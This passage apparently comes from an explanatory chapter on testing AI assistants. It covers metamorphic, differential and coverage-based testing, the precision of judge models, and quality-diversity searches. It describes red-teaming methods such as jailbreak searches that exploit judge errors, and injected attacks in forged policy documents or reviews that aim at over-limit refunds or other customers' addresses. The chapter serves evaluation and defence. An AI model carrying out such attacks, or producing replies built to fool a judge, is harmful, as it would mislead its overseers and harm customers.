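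Random sampling can break a relation by chance. If the assistant approves a return 90 percent of the time under either wording, two independent replies, one to each wording, will still differ 18 percent of the time. The tester should therefore run both versions repeatedly and compare the approval rates.

Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three older language models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. They used 36 relations and four tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and rating the sentiment of a sentence. On average, 18 percent of the tests violated the relation. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that 38 percent were false alarms rather than real faults. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so a tester who used only the best relations could expect fewer false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026),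 which presents the testing tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0 to 70 percent, depending on the relation and task.

Changes to the input that went too far, or not far enough, were the most common cause. One test was supposed to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" but turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognise. The shop could easily have a similar problem. If a rewording changes "I bought it 29 days ago" to "It arrived 29 days ago", the purchase may be more than 30 days old, and a different decision may be correct.

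Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Cho and colleagues used a small model to score how similar two answers were, and it sometimes scored two replies as different when both meant "unknown". This problem did not arise in tasks with a fixed set of labels. The shop can also avoid it by comparing the refund amounts the assistant requests rather than the sentences it writes.

Metamorphic tests miss errors that occur in both answers. In about 27 percent of the tests, the relation held although the model's first answer was wrong. In about 11 percent, the first answer was right but the relation failed. Some of these failures were false alarms, but the others were faults that a conventional test of the first question would have missed.

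Repairing a fault can be harder than finding it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), which discusses the same experiments, points out that a failed test of ordinary software leads to a specific place in the code. But the cause of a violated relation may lie in billions of model parameters, so the shop may have to work around it by changing the prompt or filtering the replies.

### Differential testing: comparing several systems

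Differential testing keeps the input the same and changes the system. The shop could run its assistant on three models, give each the same customer message and order record, and compare the refunds they request. If two models request 32 euros for an opened kettle and the third requests 40, a person should look at the case, because the majority isn't necessarily right.

The method misses mistakes that all the systems share. If the order lookup gives all three models a price of 4,500 euros for a 45-euro kettle, they will agree on the wrong price. Models from different companies may also share errors because they were trained on similar text.

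Systems can also disagree without breaking a rule. The shop's policy doesn't cover faulty items, so one model may offer a full refund, another 80 percent and a third an exchange. Comparing their answers reveals the gap in the policy.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement between models to look for gaps of this kind in developers' written requirements. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, a user asked for a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every reply from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement.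 More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

The researchers next had three judge models decide, by majority vote, whether replies from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges flagged all five replies as non-compliant or ambiguous in 9.7 percent of cases where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent where the models disagreed least. Zhang and colleagues read some of these cases and found conflicting principles, such as assuming that users have good intentions and refusing requests that might be dangerous.

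Disagreement between models helps reviewers choose which cases to read, but it doesn't prove that any output is a failure. In a sample of 1,000 requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the judges accepted all five replies in 17.9 percent of cases. Agreement can also mislead. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues count the refusals as violations because the Model Spec says models should present any point of view. That verdict is open to dispute, since the Model Spec also calls for factual accuracy.

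The judges also disagreed with each other, with any two giving the same verdict on only 68 to 77 percent of replies. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. Counting every reply flagged by at least one judge raised the 9.7 percent to 49.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues read examples and concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the Model Spec, so a better judge model alone would not resolve them.

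### Why most of a judge's flags can be wrong

A judge model can be accurate on most outputs and still be wrong about most of the failures it reports. Suppose a judge reviews 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are real failures. If it catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other outputs, it reports 90 real failures and 1,998 false ones.

| | Judge flags it | Judge accepts it | Total |
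|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable reply | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flags are correct, about 4 percent, even though the judge is correct on 98 percent of replies. A judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.9 percent of them.

The share of flags that are right is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are real failures, $s$ the share of failures that the judge catches and $f$ its false-positive rate (the share of acceptable outputs that it flags), then

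$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

When failures are rare, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate $f$. For half of its flags to be correct, the shop's judge would need an $f$ of about 0.09 percent.

The judge is still useful for choosing which replies a person should read. At one minute per reply, a person would need about 35 hours to check the flagged replies and nearly 1,700 hours to check every reply. But reporting every flagged reply as a failure would make the failure rate look 21 times as high as it is.

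A validation test can greatly overstate precision for the same reason. Suppose the shop first tries its judge on 200 replies, half of them real failures. With the same error rates, the judge flags 92 replies and is right about 90 of them, a precision of about 98 percent. Precision falls to 4 percent on the 100,000 replies only because failures are much rarer there.

### How a search exploits the judge

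An automated search for attacks keeps the inputs that its judge flags, including those flagged by mistake. Suppose one type of message makes the shop's assistant break the refund policy 1 percent of the time. With the error rates above, the judge flags about 2.9 percent of the replies. A second type never succeeds, but it gets the assistant to repeat the customer's demand at length before refusing, and the judge wrongly flags 30 percent of these replies as promises. The search will therefore keep messages of the second type about ten times as often and generate more like them. The judge's 2 percent false-positive rate no longer applies, because the search is now producing the replies that the judge gets wrong most often.

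A search that makes many attempts produces false alarms even if it doesn't learn from the judge. If the judge has a 2 percent false-positive rate and its errors are independent, it has an 87 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 100 failed attacks.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models and used a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge to select replies that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies and found 1,437 (22 percent) harmful. The paper mistakenly swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.

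Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. One judge had already labelled every reply in the study harmful, so the easy refusals were missing, and judges may do better on ordinary outputs. The result does apply to someone checking an attack tool's list of successes, since a judge has already labelled those replies harmful too.

Comparing the attacks gives some evidence that judges are less reliable when the attack uses a judge's scores to guide its search. The judge JailJudge scored pairs of harmful and harmless replies from Llama 3.1 8B. It gave the harmful reply the higher score in 64 percent of pairs when the replies came from GCG, an attack that optimises a suffix without a judge. This fell to 48 percent, slightly worse than chance, for a version of GCG that used a judge's scores during the search. These figures cover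 only one judge and one model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, so more optimisation didn't reliably produce more harmful replies.

Best-of-N doesn't use the judge to guide its attempts, but it made up to 10,000 of them per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs.

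Judges have done better in other tests. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of replies labelled by people. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks whether the reply answers each one. Its false-positive rates were 5.8 and 3.9 percent. A version of StrongREJECT that used a newer general-purpose model came second. JADES came from the same work as one of the two sets, which might have favoured it, but it also did best on the other set.

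Even in Mu's tests, a judge could have high accuracy but poor precision. The second set contained 330 replies, none an outright refusal, and 73 were successful jailbreaks, so labeling every reply a failed attack would have been 78 percent accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, agreed with the human labels on 85.5 percent of the replies, but only 64.7 percent of those it flagged as jailbreaks were successful.

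The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. If about one reply in 80 were harmful, a judge that catches 90 percent of harmful replies and has a 4 percent false-positive rate would have a precision of 22 percent. Such a low share of harmful replies is plausible for attacks that make thousands of attempts. The studies also used different versions of the StrongREJECT judge, which might explain the remaining difference.

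### Second judges, human samples and checks on actions

A tester can start by choosing a judge that raises few false alarms. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends this for jailbreak searches, even though it may lower the measured success rate of every attack. A tester looking for leaked addresses might choose differently, because missing one leak could be worse than having to read hundreds of harmless replies.

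Adding a second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the shop sends its 2,088 flagged replies to another judge with the same error rates. If the errors are independent, the second judge will confirm 81 of the 90 real failures and about 40 of the false alarms, so 67 percent of the remaining flags will be correct. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, only about 7 or 8 percent will be correct.

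Judges share mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right only 17 percent of the time on replies that all the other judges had misjudged, and agreement between judges was not a reliable sign that they were right. Asking the same judge again has a similar limit. According to Barr and colleagues, a tester can gain as much confidence as they want by asking an uncertain oracle repeatedly, but only if the oracle is right clearly more than half the time on that particular case. If the judge is usually wrong about a reply, a majority vote will confirm the error. The second judge should therefore work differently from the first, and the search should never have access to its scores.

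*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged replies for each attack goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has an independent 22 percent chance of being right, ten flags have a 92 percent chance of including at least one real success. Someone still has to check the flagged replies to find it, and all ten may be wrong if the judge is unreliable on that type of request.

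People can estimate a judge's precision from a small sample. A reader who checks a random 200 of the shop's 2,088 flagged replies should find about nine real failures, enough to show that most of the flags are wrong. Missed failures are much harder to measure. The 97,912 accepted replies contain only ten failures, so a random sample of 500 has about a 5 percent chance of including one. Testers can plant known failures among the replies to estimate how often the judge misses those kinds, though real failures may look different.

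Human labels also depend on how "harmful" is defined. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* marked a reply as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Labellers who counted only useful instructions as harmful would mark some of the same replies as harmless.

The shop can detect some failures without judging text. Barr and colleagues include database state among the things an oracle can observe. After each conversation, a short program can check whether the shop paid out more than 50 euros and whether the order lookup returned another customer's record. A reply that only sounds like a promise can't trigger the payment check, so a search succeeds on that check only if it causes an actual payment. Several of the prompt injection tests described earlier count harmful tool calls for the same reason.

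The tester can also plant an invented address in another customer's order and search the assistant's replies for it. An exact match is strong evidence of a leak, but this check would miss a reply that describes where the customer lives without quoting the address. Checks on actions can also miss failures. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the return period is over, the customer may keep the kettle, and neither the payment records nor the order lookup will show the mistake.

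## What coverage means in each approach

An oracle judges one output at a time, whereas coverage describes a whole set of tests. Let $U$ be a list of items, such as the shop's requirements or the lines of code in its refund tool, and let $T$ be a set of tests. The coverage of $T$ is

$$C(T) = \frac{|\{u \in U : \text{at least one test in } T \text{ exercises } u\}|}{|U|}.$$

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that every coverage measure needs three properties. Adding a test should never lower coverage, the order of the tests should not affect it, and it should have a known maximum so that testers can tell when to stop. A simple count of the items covered has all three properties, but the value of reaching 100 percent depends on which items are counted.

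| What the tester counts | 100 percent means | What the tests can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | every written requirement has a test | requirements nobody wrote, and failures that a harder test would find |
| Code | every line, branch or transition has run | code nobody wrote, and wrong results for values nobody tried |
| Input categories | every category has a test | failures in part of a category, and inputs that fit none |
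| Model internals | every neuron has passed a threshold | wrong answers, and untried combinations of neurons |
| Attack types | someone has tried every type on a list | new types, and stronger attacks of a listed type |

Conventional quality assurance mainly uses the first three. Fuzzers such as AFL use code coverage, and adversarial testers often report which types of attack they tried. Counting model internals began as an attempt to find a substitute for code coverage in neural networks.

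The percentage depends on how finely the tester divides the items. Suppose the shop has three tests: a question about returning an unopened kettle, a request for a 60-euro refund and a request for another customer's address. These cover 100 percent of the shop's three stated requirements. If the tester counts the three clauses of the refund policy separately, the same tests cover three of five items, or 60 percent. The tester could not tell from either figure that the policy has no rule for faulty items.

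Code coverage can be measured more or less finely. Line coverage counts `if coupon: price = price - 10` as covered after a single test with a coupon, even if no test tries a customer without one. Branch coverage requires tests of both cases, but can still miss wrong values such as the −5 days in the refund function. Coverage of input categories has a similar weakness. The 16 pairwise tests described earlier cover every pair of values but only a quarter of the triples.

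A list of attack types can give the most misleading coverage percentage. A tester who tries each of six types once has covered 100 percent of the list, but if each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the tester has only about a 6 percent chance of seeing any of them succeed.

### Why code coverage says little about a language model

The refund function has a branch for returns after 30 days, so a coverage report can show whether any test has reached it. A language model has no code specifically for returns. Its program turns each token into numbers and multiplies them by stored parameters in each layer, so a few messages execute nearly all of its code.

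In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured code coverage on fifteen neural networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. A single random input ran all of the Python code for most of the networks, and ten random inputs did so for all fifteen.

Some messages take unusual paths through the software that runs a model, for example because they are very long. Code coverage can help testers find such paths that they haven't tried, which may contain faults like Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs. But testers who have covered all of that software still don't know whether the assistant will quote the right return period.

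Code coverage is still useful for the code around the model. The shop's code for reading a refund request might have separate branches for a missing order number, an amount with a comma and an amount above 50 euros. If the report shows that no test has reached the last branch, the tester knows to write one with an amount above 50 euros. The low coverage that Xiong and colleagues found in such code is therefore a useful warning. High coverage would be less informative, because a line can run without any test checking its result.

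### Neuron coverage

A neuron in a neural network is a small unit that receives numbers and computes one number from them. Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. They treat a neuron as covered if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \text{out}(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|},$$

where $N$ is the set of neurons and $\text{out}(n, x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$. (The published formula has the symbol for "all inputs" where the definition in the text requires "at least one".)

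Suppose the shop's model had only four neurons and the threshold were 0.5. The next table gives invented outputs for five messages, with the covered neurons in bold.

| Message | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Can I return an unopened kettle after 12 days? | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B. I opened the box. How much will I get back? | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.2 |
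| C. hgfd hgfd | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.7** | 0.4 |
| D. zxq ))) 7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | **0.6** | **0.9** |
| E. Can I return an unopened kettle after 31 days? | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Messages A, B and C cover three of the four neurons, or 75 percent. Message D, a second nonsense string, raises coverage to 100 percent but tests no new behaviour, because the assistant asks the customer to rephrase, as it did for message C. If the assistant wrongly accepts the return in message E, that message is the only one that reveals a failure. But it covers no new neuron, so a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would not build on it.

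The threshold matters too. At 0.3, the first three messages already cover all four neurons. At 0.75, all five messages together cover only three.

DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, uses neuron coverage together with differential testing. It starts from an input $x$ that several networks put in the same class $c$. It picks one network $j$ and one neuron $n$ that no test has activated, then uses gradients to change the input so as to increase

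$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is network $k$'s confidence in class $c$, $f_n(x)$ is the neuron's output, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first two terms push network $j$ to disagree with the others, and the third pushes the unused neuron towards its threshold. The search found thousands of disagreements. In one, a driving network correctly turned left at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

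Differential testing supplied the oracle for these results, so they don't show how much neuron coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues tested that separately by switching the third term on and off in three trials with images of handwritten digits. Switching it on raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 percent. The altered images were also further from the originals, which the researchers took as a sign of greater diversity. They argued that diversity matters more than finding many disagreements with the same cause. But the trials changed only the lighting, so the distance mostly measured how much lighter or darker each image had become.

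Comparing pairs of images gives a better argument for neuron coverage. In one network, each image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared 74 of these on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits. Neuron coverage therefore reflects the kind of input, at least in a small image classifier.

Harel-Canada and colleagues asked in the title of a 2020 paper whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for testing neural networks. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) similarly describes the early criticism as doubt that raising neuron coverage is a sensible goal when generating tests. The four-neuron example shows why, since a search rewarded for activating unused neurons may produce odd inputs rather than wrong answers.

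### More elaborate measures of the same kind

Researchers responded with finer measures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes one of them, DeepCT, which borrows from combinatorial testing and counts combinations of neurons within a layer. Counting these combinations soon becomes impractical for a language model, since a layer of 4,096 neurons contains about 8.4 million pairs.

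Another measure, NLC, has no threshold or list of items. It grows with the variance of each neuron's outputs and with the covariance between neurons in the same layer. Kim and colleagues show that it has none of the three properties they require. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the first two tests.

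The inventors of NLC suggested ignoring any test that would lower the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5, but if they come last, it stays at 100. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered coverage by up to 10.42 percent. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues accept that a measure like this could still help a program choose which inputs to mutate.

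### Do these measures work on language models?

Most of this research used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven measures on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The paper lists six models: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5. They range from 12 million to 7 billion parameters, all small by current standards. Four of the tasks were classification (news topics, sentiment, whether two questions mean the same, and whether one sentence follows from another), and two were text generation (translation and summaries).

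| Measure | What it counts or computes |
|---|---|
| NC | neurons whose output exceeds a threshold |
| KMNC | sections reached, after dividing each neuron's range in the training data into $k$ sections |
| NBC | outputs above or below a neuron's range in the training data |
| SNAC | outputs above that range only |
| NLC | variance and covariance of outputs within each layer |
| NLC+ | the same, ignoring inputs that would lower the score |
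| CC | links between neurons in neighbouring layers that a statistical test for causation recovers |

The researchers averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. Averaging makes the calculation manageable but can hide a brief response. If a neuron's output is 0.9 for one token in a 20-token message and zero for the rest, its average is 0.045.

In their first experiment, Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds to errors. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One contained harmless noise, such as "Htow" for "How", that didn't change the model's answer. The other contained a similar change, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", that made the model wrong.

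Adding the erroneous inputs to the originals raised coverage on most measures, sometimes by a lot. On Llama 2, for example, NBC rose from 45 percent to between 62 and 68 percent, depending on the attack that produced the errors. But adding the noisy inputs had almost the same effect. In the group of models that includes Llama 2, they raised NBC by 21.6 points, compared with 22.1 for the erroneous inputs.

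Across all measures and types of model, errors added only 0.32 percent more coverage than noise. The results section also gives a figure of 0.28 percent, which is the difference between the two total gains, divided by 33 configurations (combinations of a measure, its settings and a type of model). The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 configurations the researchers tested, so it is probably real but too small to help a tester. Almost all of the rise in coverage came from adding new text, whether or not the model got it wrong.

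The difference was larger than average in one case, NC at its highest threshold, where errors raised coverage by 4.1 points in the same group of models and noise raised it by 1.9. Even there, a tester who saw only the rise in coverage could not tell which kind of input had caused it.

**Diversity.** The second experiment compared a set of 5,000 different real texts with two sets of slightly altered copies of a few texts, one larger than the other. Ren and colleagues expected the varied set to have the highest coverage and the smaller set of copies the lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 configurations for the classification tasks, and in 44 of 55 when the generation tasks are included, although the paper's summary gives the total as 56.

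Kim and colleagues object to this way of judging a coverage measure because coverage and diversity differ. Forty differently worded questions about day 12 are diverse in language but cover only one of the refund function's three ranges of days, while three nearly identical questions about days −5, 12 and 45 cover all three. The 26 successes therefore show that the measures usually follow diversity, but they don't show that a test set with higher coverage is a better test.

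The third experiment compared three test sets: 2,500 texts from a single class (such as one news topic), 5,000 texts from that class, and 2,500 texts from each of two classes. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. If the second set contains the first, its coverage can't be lower under a measure that never falls when tests are added. The second and third sets are the same size, so comparing them is more informative. Two of the three exceptions came from BERT at low thresholds, where 5,000 texts from one class already covered almost every neuron.

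A tester who knows each text's class can count the classes covered. Neuron coverage is more useful when the texts have no labels, and Ren and colleagues suggest using it to choose which texts to pay people to label.

**Guiding a fuzzer.** The last experiment used coverage as AFL does. Starting from 1,000 seeds, the program made 10,000 new texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. It kept texts that raised coverage for further mutation. The table shows how many of the 10,000 texts changed the model's answer in the classification tasks.

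| Guidance | Texts that changed the answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | 15.89% |
| NC | 1,604 | 16.04% |
| NBC | 1,815 | 18.15% |
| SNAC | 1,801 | 18.01% |
| All three | 2,045 | 20.45% |

The combined signal gained 4.56 percentage points, the figure in the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 3.35 percent, but nothing in the results supports that number. In relative terms, the search found about 29 percent more errors. NC alone gained only 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance.

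Two details make the combined result harder to interpret. NBC already counts nearly everything that SNAC counts, so it is surprising that adding SNAC and NC to it helped so much, and the paper doesn't report how much the counts varied between runs. The comparison also gave each strategy the same number of texts rather than the same computing time. Random mutation would have needed about 2,900 more texts to find as many errors, so guidance saves time only if measuring coverage is faster than running those extra texts. Ren and colleagues don't report how long random mutation took. With all three measures, the guided search took about 265 seconds on classification and more than two hours on the generation tasks.

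Ren and colleagues conclude that current measures can assess simple kinds of diversity but are mostly ineffective at revealing errors. They did not test prompt injection, which they suggest would need new mutations and threat models.

### LeCov: measures designed for language models

One response is that these measures failed because researchers designed them for image classifiers. In *LeCov*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) proposed nine measures that account for how a language model writes a reply one token at a time. Jiayang Song and Lei Ma worked on both this study and the one by Ren and colleagues.

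Four of the measures describe the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens. Each calculates one statistic per head, either the mean, the variance or one of two descriptions of the distribution's shape, then counts how many sections of the possible range the tests have reached. Three others count neurons. The simplest, IHNC, counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold at any step of the reply, so a brief activation counts even if the neuron's average activation is low. The last two measure how uncertain the model is about each token.

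Xie and colleagues used the measures to guide mutation on two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The fuzzer looked for false answers to factual questions and for toxic continuations, and judge models served as the oracles. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, 76 percent of the tests guided by the new measures caused a failure on average, compared with 57 percent for three other methods. On Vicuna, the figures were 49 and 43 percent.

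Two of those three methods were versions of AutoDAN, an attack tool that evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The fairest comparison is with the third, which ran the same mutation loop but chose at random which inputs to keep. On one set of factual questions, the random method caused failures in 60 percent of tests, while IHNC caused them in 86 percent. This is a much larger gain than Ren and colleagues found with the older measures.

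The study leaves some doubt about the cause. IHNC gave the best results in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, but its coverage quickly approaches the maximum. In a separate experiment on the same Llama 2 model, 1,000 tests generated from questions in a single category covered 91 percent of the neurons, and tests from all categories covered 99.6 percent. With so few neurons left to cover, coverage can't have guided the search for long. Some mutations also deleted or swapped random words. A question with a missing word may have a different correct answer or none, so the judge may have counted some reasonable replies as failures.

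Ren and colleagues did not test the newer LeCov measures, and Xie and colleagues did not compare errors with harmless noise. That comparison would show whether the LeCov measures respond to errors or, like the older measures, mainly to new text. Either way, the shop could use them only if it ran an open model itself.

### Grids of topics, users and attacks

The alternative is to measure coverage by what the messages mean. For example, the shop could draw a grid with ten topics, four kinds of customer and six types of attack, which makes 240 cells, and write at least one test for each cell. The grid helps to spread the tests out. If a language model wrote 240 prompts and they fell into the cells at random, they would fill only about 152 cells.

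The main objection to the grid is that even full coverage reaches only what its author thought of, and the failures that matter most may be ones nobody thought of. Suppose the assistant forgets the 50-euro limit after the twentieth message in a conversation. If the grid has no dimension for conversation length, the shop can fill all 240 cells with short conversations and miss this failure every time. Measuring coverage by lines of code or neurons avoids this objection, since they exist whether or not a tester thinks of them, but in a language model neither corresponds closely to anything the shop cares about.

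The shop can check part of the grid against its own records. If someone sorts 500 real conversations into the ten topics and 60 fit none of them, the topics leave out about 12 percent of current traffic. This check is weaker for attack types, because the records contain only attacks that someone has tried and the shop has noticed.

Cells also count equally toward the percentage, even though they differ in importance and in how much they contain. One cell may represent thousands of conversations a day and another only one a year.

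### Distance between prompts

A tester can measure coverage without defining categories by using an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers. Prompts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The tester can then calculate the average distance between the lists and treat a higher average as better coverage.

This average fails Kim and colleagues' first condition. If two prompts are 10 units apart and the tester adds a third halfway between them, the average distance falls from 10 to 6.7, although the larger set tests more. Nonsense can also raise the average, because a random string may be far from every real question, and it can raise neuron coverage for much the same reason.

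A better version measures the share of real customer messages that lie within a chosen distance of at least one test. This share never falls when the shop adds a test, doesn't depend on the order of the tests and can't exceed 100 percent. Nonsense strings no longer raise it, since no customer message is near them. A message far from every test shows the tester where the next test should go.

A similar objection to the one about the grid still applies, since somebody chose the embedding model and the distance. "I have not opened the box" and "I have now opened the box" may have very similar embeddings, so a test of one would count as covering the other. The measure is also limited to messages that customers have already sent, and an attacker may write something unlike any of them.

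### Quality-diversity search

Adversarial testers can combine a grid with a search. An ordinary attack search tries to find the single worst input, and often returns many versions of one successful trick. Quality-diversity search looks for the strongest attack in every cell of a grid. MAP-Elites, a well-known algorithm of this kind, works roughly as follows when applied to prompts:

1. Draw a grid, for example with the attacker's goals as rows and the types of attack as columns.
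2. Write a few starting prompts and put each in its cell.
3. Pick a prompt from the grid and have a language model rewrite it, perhaps for a different goal or type of attack.
4. Run the new prompt several times, estimate its success rate and decide which cell it belongs to.
5. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it beats the prompt already there, then return to step 3.

After many rounds, the shop's grid might look like this, with the success rate of the strongest attack found in each cell:

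| Attacker's goal | Plain request | Forged policy document | Role play | Text in a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above 50 euros | 0% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Another customer's address | 0% | 2% | 0% | 40% |
| False promise of a refund | 1% | 25% | 20% | 15% |

A search for the single worst input would have reported only the 40 percent attack. The grid also shows that forged documents are a weakness for two of the three goals, which suggests repairing that weakness first.

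"Coverage" can mean the share of cells the search has tried, or the share in which it has found an attack that works at least 5 percent of the time. Here the search has tried all twelve cells (100 percent) and found such an attack in seven (58 percent). High coverage in the first sense is good because it means the search was broad, but in the second sense it is bad because it means the assistant is vulnerable in many cells.

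The search also keeps weak attacks if they are the best in their cells. The forged document that obtains an address only 2 percent of the time stays in the grid, and a rewritten version may be much better at obtaining refunds. In this respect, quality-diversity search is closer to AFL than to LLM-Fuzzer, which keeps only successful attacks.

The success rates in such a grid are probably too high, because the search keeps whichever prompt did best. Suppose a tester tries 50 prompts for one cell, running each ten times, and each prompt's true success rate is 10 percent. There is a 97 percent chance that at least one prompt will succeed three or more times, giving the cell a rate of 30 percent or higher. The tester should run each winner again on fresh conversations before reporting its rate. The judge's mistakes can also inflate the rates, since a prompt that the judge reliably misgrades as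 a success can stay in a cell indefinitely.

A person also designed this grid, and the search can only fill the columns it has. A program could form the cells by grouping prompts that an embedding model places close together, but the choice of embedding model would then determine which attacks counted as different. The shop can test the grid more directly by asking a few people who haven't seen it to attack the assistant. If they find 20 attacks that work and five fit none of the columns, the list of attack types is incomplete, even if every cell in the grid is full.

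## What can be concluded when a test finds no failure

If the shop runs its tests overnight and nothing fails, what the result means depends on how the tester chose the inputs. A clean sample of real conversations puts an upper limit on the failure rate among customers. A clean fuzzing campaign limits the chance that the same fuzzer will soon find a failure. When an attack fails, the shop learns only that one attacker with one budget did not succeed.

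### Conversations sampled from real use

Suppose the shop picks $n$ conversations at random from its usage distribution, the mix of inputs that real customers send. If the assistant fails in each one independently with probability $p$, all $n$ pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

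because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. After 3,000 clean conversations, the shop can therefore put the failure rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. At 20,000 conversations a day, that still allows 20 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the shop would need 60,000 clean conversations, or three full days of traffic.

The 95 percent means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1 percent, more than 95 percent of such tests would find at least one failure. It isn't the probability that the rate is below 0.1 percent, which would also depend on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

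A single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, or 32 failures a day for the shop. Repairing the fault and rerunning only the failed conversation doesn't restore the old limit, because the repaired assistant is a new system that hasn't yet been tested on 3,000 fresh conversations.

The calculation also assumes that the oracle detects every failure. If a judge model detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2 percent. A lack of independence between tests can raise it even more. As with the reworded test cases described earlier, 300 situations in ten wordings each may amount to only 300 independent observations, which would raise the limit to 1 percent, or 200 failures a day. The sample must also match the period the shop cares about. Conversations from November are weak evidence about January, when people return Christmas presents.

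The $3/n$ rule doesn't apply to a suite written from the requirements, because its cases aren't a sample of customers' messages. If every test passes, that supports conclusions only about the cases in the suite. One pass is enough to show that the refund function handles an input correctly until the code changes. But if the assistant passes the same case 20 times, that shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that its probability of failing that case is below about 14 percent.

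### Fuzzing and the chance of something new

A tester can also use the $3/n$ rule on a fuzzer that draws every input independently from a fixed generator, but the limit then applies to the fuzzer's inputs, and an oracle must check every output. Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest can estimate from an incomplete sample how likely the next insect is to belong to a species they haven't caught yet.

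Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to fuzzing. The name stands for "Software Testing and Analysis as Discovery of Species". A test input takes the place of an insect, and the behaviour it causes, such as its path through the code, takes the place of a species. The discovery probability is the probability that the next input shows a behaviour that the campaign hasn't seen before. The residual risk is the probability that the next input reveals a failure when none has turned up so far. If failing inputs always behave differently from passing ones, the first failure must also be a new behaviour, so

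$$\text{residual risk} \le \text{discovery probability}.$$

The Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability is

$$\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of behaviours that have occurred exactly once in $n$ inputs. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher, whose operators picked three-letter groups from a book. An online textbook chapter, The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, simulates 2,000 such messages. In the simulation, 802 groups appeared exactly once, which gives an estimate of 40.1 percent. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 percent used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

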